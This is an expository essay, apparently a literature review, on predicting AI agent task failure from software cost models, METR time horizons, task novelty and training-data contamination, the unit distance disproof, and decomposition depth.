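With the correct size, the 22% error comes from the formula alone. If the estimator expects the program to be half its true length, most of the error comes from the size estimate. The guess of 130,000 lines produces the best estimate only because the error in the size nearly cancels the error in the formula. To find out whether the formula or the size estimates need improving, a firm would have to keep its early size estimates and rerun the model with the true size once the project is finished.

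After calibration, COCOMO and SLIM tracked actual effort more closely than function points and ESTIMACS did. Kemerer noted that the comparison unfairly favored COCOMO and SLIM because it used the projects' true sizes rather than estimates.

Managers mostly blame inaccurate estimates on changes in the work itself. In a survey by Lederer and Prasad that Arnuphaptrairong summarises, 116 managers and analysts rated 24 possible causes. The top three were frequent requests for changes by users, users' poor understanding of their own requirements, and overlooked tasks. All three make the job differ from what the estimator had in mind, so a better formula would not help. However, the possible cause that correlated most strongly with actual inaccuracy was that performance reviews ignored whether estimates had been met, with a correlation of 0.45, against 0.20 for overlooked tasks.

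### Which ratings were needed

Each of COCOMO II's 22 ratings takes time and judgement. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, which Menzies wrote with Boehm and three others, tests how much the ratings contribute. The researchers used four sets of projects with COCOMO ratings, two of them from NASA. They estimated each project's effort in turn and trained the newer methods only on the other projects in its set. They measured error as 100% minus Standardised Accuracy, so guessing scores 100% and lower is better.

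The weights from 2000 held up well. None of the newer methods, which included regression trees, several kinds of analogy and a regression method from 2015, ranked above COCOMO II on any of the four data sets. On the more recent NASA set, COCOMO II had a median error of 34% in one comparison, against 46% for regression trees and 90% for the 2015 method. The comparison favoured COCOMO II, since Boehm was a co-author and all the data were in COCOMO's format. One of the four sets was also part of the data used to set the 2000 weights, but COCOMO II did well on the other three too.

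The results are also evidence against the view that size alone is enough to predict effort. Estimates based on the one or three projects closest in length were significantly less accurate than COCOMO II's on three of the four data sets. On the fourth, which has only 17 projects, the error was 37% for COCOMO II and 47% for the better size-only method, a difference that was not statistically significant. But copying the effort of projects of similar length is a crude way to use size, and a curve fitted to size and effort might have been more accurate.

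Menzies and colleagues then simplified the model in three ways at once. They reduced the rating scale from up to six levels to three (below nominal, nominal and above), set the model's two constants from only eight projects, and dropped the ratings that were least informative about effort in those projects, though they always kept size. The table gives median errors as a percentage of the error of guessing.

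| Data set | Projects | Full COCOMO II | Simplified, all ratings | Simplified, half the ratings | Simplified, a quarter of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, to 2010 | 17 | 34 | 40 | 41 | 50 |
| COCOMO, to 2005 | 93 | 13 | 19 | 22 | 27 |
| NASA, to 1993 | 92 | 14 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| COCOMO, 1981 | 63 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Dropping half the ratings made little difference to the simplified model's accuracy on any of the four sets, but dropping three-quarters reduced it more on two of them. On the 2005 data the full model was clearly better than all the simplified ones, mainly because calibration had made the simplified models' estimates worse. The error was still 23% even when the researchers kept every rating and recalibrated the constants on all the other projects.

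The experiment gives no fixed list of ratings that an estimator can skip, because the procedure chose the ratings again for every training set. However, Briand and colleagues report what their methods selected. The Finnish companies had rated each project on 15 factors, from the logical complexity of the software to the skills of the staff. The researchers fitted a regression six times, leaving out a different company's projects each time. All six regressions used size, the type of organisation and the type of computer. Among the ratings, all six used the volatility of the requirements, three used logical complexity and three used quality requirements. Ten of the 15 ratings, including all four for staff skills, never entered a regression.

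Regression trees used none of the ratings, only size, type of organisation and, in four of the six cases, type of computer, yet they were at least as accurate as any other method. An estimator could therefore have dropped all 15 ratings for these business projects without losing accuracy. This may not hold for more varied work, and the researchers still considered the errors far from satisfactory. The absence of staff skills is surprising, since the people on a project carry more weight in COCOMO II than anything except size. Requirements volatility, the most useful rating, is also the hardest to supply in advance, because it describes changes that haven't happened yet.

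Kemerer came to a similar view of the ratings in *An empirical validation of software cost estimation models* (1987), the journal version of the earlier test. He concluded that none of the four models sufficiently reflected the factors that make some projects more productive than others.

### Estimating single tasks from their descriptions

A benchmark task for an agent is much smaller than the projects in these tests. It is closer to a "user story", a sentence or two about something the software should do, which many software teams now use as their unit of planning. The team gives each story a number of points to represent effort. Points have no fixed size, so one team may give five points to a story that another team would give three. If a computer could predict story points from the text, nobody would need to rate any features.

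Choetkiertikul and colleagues built Deep-SE, a neural network that predicts a story's points from its title and description. It turns the words into numbers and combines them into a representation of the whole text, which it uses to make the prediction. In 2019 they reported that it beat simpler methods on all 16 open-source projects they tried.

In *Agile Effort Estimation*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) repeated the test on the same 16 projects and on 26 newer datasets. Their strongest baseline ignored the text and gave every new story the median points of the project's past stories. Deep-SE was significantly better than this baseline in only 8 of 42 cases. Training it on additional stories from a company's other projects did not help. Tawosi and colleagues concluded that similarity of meaning is not enough to tell large stories from small ones. For example, "Add a filter to the search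 page" may take an hour in one program and a month in another.

They also found faults in earlier work that had made prediction look easier than it is. In 11 of the 16 original tests of whether Deep-SE could learn from one project and predict another, more than 97% of the training stories dated from after the second project had begun, so no team could have had them when it needed the estimates. They also found a bug in the error calculation for GPT2SP, a later system built on a language model. After the correction, GPT2SP was significantly better than the median baseline on only 3 of 16 projects.

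Other results are a little more favourable. Tawosi and colleagues cite a test on 4,727 stories from a healthcare data company in which Deep-SE beat the baselines by a small margin. They also describe a 2018 experiment in which Scott and Pfahl predicted story points from facts about the developers, such as their reputation and workload. These facts worked better than the stories' text, and adding the text to them made the predictions worse.

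Large language models have since done better than networks trained for the task. *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on stories from the same 16 projects. Without any examples from the project, Kimi K2's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with the teams' story points. DeepSeek-V3.2's had 0.39, and those of small versions of Gemini and GPT-5 had about 0.35. Two neural networks trained on 80% of each project's data reached 0.31 and 0.34.

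Five examples from the project, chosen to cover its whole range of points, raised the correlation to 0.45 for both Kimi and DeepSeek. This kind of local calibration takes little effort, and it helped even models that already ordered the stories fairly well. Shetty and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two stories was larger, but this worked less well than comparing separate estimates for each story. DeepSeek was right 63% of the time when asked directly and 74% of the time when its estimates were compared.

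A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the differences between stories unexplained, and it may overstate the models' accuracy. The data have been public since the late 2010s, so some of the stories and their points may have been in the models' training data. Story points are also estimates, so a model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce the team's own guesses, including its mistakes, rather than predict how long the work would take.

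## Task length as a predictor of failure

For agent tasks, the nearest counterpart to program size in a cost model is human completion time, also called task length. But a cost model estimates human effort, whereas a predictor based on task length takes that effort as its input. Task length therefore already reflects anything that slows people down, such as complicated logic or awkward tools. A separate complexity rating can improve the prediction only if complexity affects agents more, or less, than it affects people.

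METR developed the best-known method of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) summarised each agent's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

### Timing the people

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, mostly software tasks, take people between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems, each rated at 8 hours.

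METR measures a task's length by timing software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists it hires, who have about five years' experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, compared with two and a half for the ordinary average.

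METR leaves out people's failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. On the two groups of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raises agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. If nobody has completed a task, METR's researchers estimate how long it would take.

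### From length to a chance of success

Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. METR then finds the curve that best fits the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the task length, h is the agent's time horizon and b is a slope. The logarithms are base 2, so the prediction depends on how many doublings separate the task length from the horizon. This is the formula of item response theory, with b × log2 h as the ability and b × log2 t as the difficulty. The difference is that the task lengths are measured times, and only h and b are fitted to the agent's results.

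The average slope on METR's tasks is about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* An agent with this slope and a 4-hour horizon would have about a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task. The task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)).

| Task length | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
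|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 shorter | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 longer | 23% |

Many users would want better than even odds of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so b times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. With b at 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about 5. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon, or 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

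The same arithmetic puts the 99% horizon at about 70 seconds, but that number means little. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Few benchmarks come close to that standard, given the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

The formula's prediction also depends on whose time is entered. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the code. When they fixed issues in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better. If a maintainer says a job will take one hour, entering that time gives the agent in the table a 77% chance of success. But a contractor could take 5 to 18 hours, which would put the chance between 45% and 21%.

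### Predicting the average and predicting the task

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and compared it with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Length accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rate between tasks. This is high for a single feature, but averaging over many models and runs removes much of the noise that affects a forecast for one agent.

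*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the same figure by estimating task difficulty from model results, without using human times. It fitted a form of item response theory to results from several benchmarks, giving each task a difficulty and a second number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then compared the difficulties with the human times for METR's tasks. The points lay close to a straight line, which accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder would be expected to take a person about 11.5 times as long.

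This is good evidence that the link does not depend on METR's way of fitting curves, but weaker evidence that it holds for other tasks, because the human times come from the same METR tasks. Liu and colleagues then used the line to estimate human times for other benchmarks from the models' results. That may save the cost of hiring people, but it can't predict failure, since the models have to attempt the tasks first.

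METR's tasks also range from about a second to 30 hours, and length, like program size, predicts failure partly because the range is so wide. Within a narrower range it can be much less useful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and fitted a curve, rather than METR's straight line, to the relation between length and difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a three-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line did.

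Even where length predicts success well on average, agents can have very different success rates on tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. If length alone set the chance of success and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have ended in all passes or all failures, but 83% did.

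Length can therefore forecast roughly how many two-hour tasks GPT-5 will fail, but it is a poor guide to which ones.

### Horizons longer than a working day

The problem is worse for the most capable agents because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks in January. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours.

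METR estimates that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Cost modellers allowed for the same factor of four in early estimates of program size. A task listed at four hours might therefore really take one hour or sixteen. For the agent with a four-hour horizon, using the true length would change the predicted chance of success from 50% to 77% or 23%.

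Early in 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Other reasonable analyses of the same results gave quite different estimates.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
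| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Rough correction for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |

In the second row, the 50% horizon falls even though the record on short tasks improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. A steep curve would give those failures almost no probability, so the best-fitting curve is shallow and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon. With the standard method, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, one-tenth of its 50% horizon instead of the usual one-fifth.

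In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used a new suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Capabilities on some tasks are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding, so an agent's time horizon on coding tasks may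 overstate its chances on open-ended research of the same length.

These problems have less effect on METR's best-known result, the rate at which horizons grow. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is more stable because an error that doubles every horizon leaves it unchanged. However, predicting whether an agent will fail a particular task requires the horizon itself.

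### Horizons for other kinds of work

An agent has different horizons for different kinds of work. When METR compared nine benchmarks in mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and mathematics contests. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the gap is fiftyfold, an agent with a four-hour horizon for software tasks would have a horizon of about five minutes for screen tasks. Its chance of completing an hour-long task would be about 10% for screen work, compared with 77% for software.

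A short horizon can still be useful because length still predicts failure, just at a different scale. The method doesn't work when the slope is close to zero. METR treats a slope below 0.25 as too weak, since doubling the length then raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. It excludes any benchmark where more than half the models have slopes below 0.25.

For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Its odds of success roughly halved, whereas a slope of 0.6 would have cut them at least tenfold. This may be partly because people can skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long they need to answer. But METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which METR knew the length of the relevant parts of each video, and found little or no relation between that length and the model's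 success.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. This result is harder to explain, because the jobs resemble METR's own tasks and their prices should reflect the hours involved.

Both of these cases use a stand-in for human time. A more serious objection is that human time itself was only weakly related to AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks in a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which Nguyen and Fithian cite. The strong result on METR's suite may therefore be due in large part to its tasks being self-contained, clearly specified and automatically graded. Consistent with this, agents do worse on tasks that METR rates as "messier", even when the tasks are equally long.

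Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap on real work is very large. In Naam's comparison, the 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than METR-style figures for equally capable models. The METR-style figures are extrapolated from general capability scores, so the ratios are rough. Still, a company that wants to predict failures on its own work would be wise to fit the horizon to its own results, just as firms had to recalibrate COCOMO.

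### When people and machines find different things slow

METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that cannot be split trivially into independent parts. Searching ten million words for a few relevant sentences would take a person about 670 hours at an ordinary reading speed, but it does not count as a long task because a computer can divide the text among many copies of a model and finish quickly. Likewise, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. The agent in the earlier example should solve about 770 of them, whereas treating them as a single 1,000-hour task would put its chance of success below 1%.

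Giving people the same tools as the agents removes another difference between them. Adding up 50,000 numbers by hand takes days, but a person with a computer can do it in a minute, so METR would record a minute.

Task length also predicts failure poorly for work that people do quickly and machines do badly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. OSWorld, a screen-based benchmark, attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. People see and click a button with little effort, so this step adds almost nothing to the human time. Separate horizons for each type of work can account for this, but only if someone knows a task's type in advance. A programming task that includes one awkward step on a website has no obvious type.

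Human time depends partly on how familiar the work is to the person, which may be very different from how familiar it is to the agent, and neither of METR's rules removes this difference. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they have less to look up. Much of a task's human time may be spent finding out things the model already knows. The Django username bug, for example, could take a person a long time and still be trivial for a model that remembers the fix.

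## Novelty as a predictor of failure

People who expect agents to fail at novel tasks may mean "novel" in any of three senses. The task may be new to the people who would otherwise do it, which is roughly what cost modellers rated as precedentedness. It may be unlike the text and code the agent's model was trained on. Or it may require an idea that nobody has had.

A task can be novel in one sense and ordinary in another.

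| Task | New to the people? | Far from the training data? | Needs a new idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username bug, given to a newcomer | yes | no | no |
| Reply to an email about last week's conversation | no | yes | no |
| Unpublished change to a public library, made by its maintainer | no | partly | no |
| Disproof of a famous conjecture | the question no, the method yes | partly | yes |

In Epoch AI's email example, the person who had the conversation knows what it was about, but the model lacks that information. A transcript in the prompt would supply it, so an agent may be able to do a task far from its training data if someone provides the missing information.

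A task's novelty to people is a poor guide to whether an agent will fail at it, even though a manager can easily measure it by asking the team or looking up its past projects. Work that is new to a team may be familiar to the model, and METR's task lengths already include the extra time people need for unfamiliar work.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders usually have to rely on indirect measures.

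The simplest way to estimate a task's novelty is to compare its release date with the training cutoff, the date when the model's training data end. But a task published after the cutoff may closely resemble older ones, and material from before the cutoff may be rare in the training data. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested models without tools on 29 versions of three Python libraries. On functions that had changed between versions, most models did worse as the versions got newer, and nearness to the cutoff did not explain the decline. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to training on code from many versions mixed together.

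Another approach is to search the training data for overlapping text, which is possible for Olmo 3, an open model, because its developers provide the data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. For instance, one test question is to write a function that flattens a list of lists, and the training data contain such a function with different names and a different method. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions they took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The standard overlap filters that AI companies use each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates.

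Overlap between an agent's answer and the reference solution is easier to check, but it detects only copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports too little overlap for agents to have copied the reference code word for word. An agent that remembered the idea of a fix but wrote its own code would also pass this check.

A judge model can recognise duplicates that share no wording. Spiesberger and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash and compared its verdicts with their own on 190 pairs. For CodeForces, it missed 30% of the pairs in which the training example covered only part of the test problem. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At that rate, a judge reading 10,000 training examples that included four real duplicates could wrongly flag about 550 others. The researchers therefore gave the judge only the texts most similar to each question. Someone without the training data can still ask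 a judge how novel a task seems, as researchers did for METR's tasks in June 2026, but the answer then depends on the judge's own impression of what is common.

The last measure is a small model's uncertainty. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task. They then ran a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on that text to get the probability p of each possible next token at every point. Uncertainty is measured as the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is 1 bit if two tokens each have a 50% chance and 0.08 bits if one has 99% and the other 1%. Entropy carries some information about difficulty, but it is a muddled measure of novelty. An unusual project name raises it without making the task harder, and it depends on Qwen's training data, which may differ from that of the agent's model.

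Krsteski and Meyer also looked for tasks that were easier for agents than the tasks' features suggested, since agents may have seen those tasks before. For Django 11451, whose fix GPT-5.2 could produce from memory, their full predictor put the difficulty 0.05 standard deviations above the benchmark's average, but the observed difficulty was 0.51 standard deviations below it. This is only one example, and the method needs the agents' results, so it can't help before a run.

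### Fresh tasks against older ones

If distance from the training data causes failure, agents should do worse on recently published tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark built from bugs reported since January 2024. Using the OpenHands scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings.

The newer benchmark may simply be harder, which could explain this large difference without novelty. Human reviewers had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but not those in the new benchmark. Within the new benchmark, success showed no clear trend with the date of the bug. The agent solved 22.96% of the bugs from projects that are also in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of the bugs from other projects. The first group has only 216 bugs, so this four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

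*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trend. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the SWE-Edit scaffold on 304 Python bugs. These are the average success rates when each bug's predecessors had already been fixed correctly.

| Age of the bug when the model came out | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 46.7% |
| 1 to 2 years | 53.2% |
| 2 to 4 years | 56.5% |
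| Over 4 years | 65.9% |

Older bugs have had more time to spread through the training data, which may explain the trend. But the bugs come from several benchmarks, and success ranged from 41.4% on bugs from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which are all recent, to 74.4% on those from SWE-rebench. The trend may therefore reflect how tasks were chosen for each benchmark rather than the age of the bugs.

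*FIRE-Bench* (2026) separates novelty from difficulty by grouping its tasks by difficulty. Agents try to rediscover published findings through research and are scored on how well their claims match. OpenHands ran with o4-mini and with GPT-5 on 40 tasks, which gives six comparisons between findings published before and after the cutoff. The newer findings scored lower in three comparisons and higher in the other three. With so few tasks, the benchmark could have missed a moderate effect.

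Results are also inconsistent for models answering questions without tools. All nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) did worse on puzzles posted after their cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 66.7% to 60.7% and Grok 4.7 from 56.5% to 32.0%. But there were only 56 newer puzzles, and only the three largest drops were more than twice the standard error. *Test of Time* (2025) reports no decline after the cutoff for eight leading models on questions generated from research papers. It also reports that rewording questions from an existing coding benchmark removed a decline that others had found there, so the release-date test can give different results for the same underlying problems.

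Newly written tasks avoid the problem of published solutions. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026), engineers wrote 100 tasks whose solutions had never been public, nearly all of them changes to open-source projects. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that were hard for current models. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of original tasks, the top models score about 72%. These scores can't isolate the effect of novelty, because the tasks also differ from older ones in size and grading, but they do show that the best agents can often succeed without a published fix.

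### Familiar tasks in disguise

A cleaner test keeps the task the same but makes it look unfamiliar. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this to SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote some of the code without changing its behavior. The renaming might turn Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, for example. They tested four models, all in a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent.

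| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaked solutions. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, and alone lowered each of the other three models' scores by 6 to 7 points. Of those three, only DeepSeek lost points when the bug report was reworded, and it lost 2.

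The new names might have been worse, which would make the tasks harder for anyone. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them, or about 19, with and without the disguise. This supports the view that the disguise lowers success on older tasks by removing familiarity, but the test is small. If success had fallen by the same proportion as on the older tasks, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could hide a difference of that size.

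The agents still kept between 75% and 92% of their original success rates. Most of their extra work went into navigating the code. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions in the original code and 217 in the disguised version, but submitted the same fix in both.

Spiesberger and colleagues altered the training data instead of the tasks. They trained three small models (7 to 9 billion parameters, no tools) on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were semantic duplicates of questions from half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Each duplicated question had four duplicates, based on the rate the researchers had found in Olmo 3's data. On the other half of the puzzles, which had no duplicates in the training data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without any duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during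 training. Training on questions of the same kind can thus make a new question easier for a model, and checking whether that particular question is in the training data would not detect this.

### Why novelty should cause failure

The argument for using novelty as a predictor has four premises:

1. A model's skill at a task comes largely from similar material in its training data.
2. The training data contain little that would help with a novel task.
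3. The agent can't make up for this during the run.
4. Someone can tell in advance how novel the task is.

The experiments with disguised code and duplicated puzzles are good evidence that similar material helps. They suggest that the effect is moderate, around 6 to 14 points.

Training data may still contain much that is useful for a novel task. An unpublished change to a public software library is new as a whole, but the library, the programming language and the usual ways of making such changes are familiar. Novelty matters less when a task combines familiar parts in a new way.

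Whether an agent can make up for missing knowledge depends on the scaffold and on how the model uses it. In Cipollone and colleagues' tests, putting the right documentation in the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Among the models that Chen and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored the disguised code the most, and its performance dropped the least. But an agent looks up missing information only if it notices the gap, and it may not notice, because code written for an old version of a library can run without an error and still be wrong.

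The last premise is the weakest because every available measure of novelty can also reflect something else. A predictor could therefore show no effect of novelty even if novelty does cause failures.

### An idea nobody had had

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős showed that points in a square grid can give n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. One simplified version of the proof gives an ε of about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed positive number refutes the conjecture.

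Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain how the disproof works in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers. The natural way to extend it is to choose another number system and take more and more points from it. Their co-author Will Sawin shows that this only reproduces Erdős's result, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The model instead used a series of increasingly complex systems and kept the bound on the size of the points fixed.

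Mathematicians already knew the question, and most of the tools were in the literature, so presumably in the training data too, but the combination was new. Jacob Tsimerman, another co-author, had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity and made no progress.

W. T. Gowers proposes measuring a proof by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, which suits this third sense of novelty. Without a 10-bit hint, the expert would have to try about 1,000 possibilities, and without a 20-bit hint, about a million. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests hints such as looking for a counterexample, generalising the grid and letting the complexity of the number system grow, and guesses that the whole series would be fairly short. But nobody can write the hints before knowing the proof, and the length of the series depends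 on the expert.

The mathematicians also disagree about how original the idea was. Arul Shankar credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but says they had no particular reason to try. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) offers some evidence that other models could also find the idea. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without internet access in a system that carries partial results from one round to the next, independently found the central structure of OpenAI's solution, although the people who ran it already knew that the conjecture was false.

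### Cheap checking as an explanation

The success on the unit distance problem is unsurprising if the problem required little novelty. Another possible explanation is that a proof is much easier to check than to find. If one run in 1,000 succeeds, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and because checking is easy, the researchers can pick it out. They may therefore have a correct proof from an agent that nearly always fails.

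OpenAI's model produced the mathematics of its disproof in a single run, but one run doesn't show how often it succeeds. Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood points out that the published result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The disproof shows that agents can have new ideas, but they may still fail more often when a task requires one.

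However, checking can't produce the idea for a proof. According to Shankar, the model's written reasoning shows that it tried ideas from many areas of mathematics and worked out the proof methodically once it had found the crucial one. Checking the unit distance proof also took experts in number theory, and Victor Wang thought the work might have been harder if the simplified argument had been a bit longer.

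Ease of checking still seems a better explanation than low novelty. The case for low novelty rests largely on judgements made after seeing the proof, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Ease of checking also fits METR's finding in November that models produced nothing useful when asked to design new evaluations. Designing evaluations doesn't obviously need a more original idea than overturning an 80-year-old conjecture, but the results are much harder to grade. A direct test would compare tasks that need equally new ideas but differ in how hard their answers are to check.

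## Decomposition depth as a predictor of failure

A task can be hard even when every step is familiar, because there are so many steps. Counting them requires dividing the task into subtasks. A subtask graph shows these subtasks, with an arrow from each one to any other that needs its result. Suppose an agent has to look up three suppliers' prices and then write a comparison. The graph has four subtasks, with an arrow from each look-up to the comparison. The decomposition depth is the number of subtasks on the longest chain. Here it is two, because the longest chain is one look-up followed by the comparison.

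Putting a tomato into a closed fridge has fewer subtasks but greater depth. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) divides it into three stages: opening the fridge, putting the tomato in and shutting the door. Each stage depends on the one before it, so the depth is three.

Neither figure is the number of actions an agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which the agent changed only two things in the outside world. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. A high action count may therefore result from failures rather than cause them, and nobody knows the count before the run.

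Depth can be known in advance, but it depends on who draws the graph. If someone splits each price look-up into finding the supplier's website and reading the price, the first example has seven subtasks and a depth of three, though the work is the same. Counting conventions differ too. *WEAVE* (2026), a benchmark of linked coding tasks, counts subtasks when it describes a chain and arrows when it scores one, so a chain of five subtasks has a depth of five by the first count and four by the second.

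### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n required steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

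H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, increases that length about tenfold, to 693 steps.

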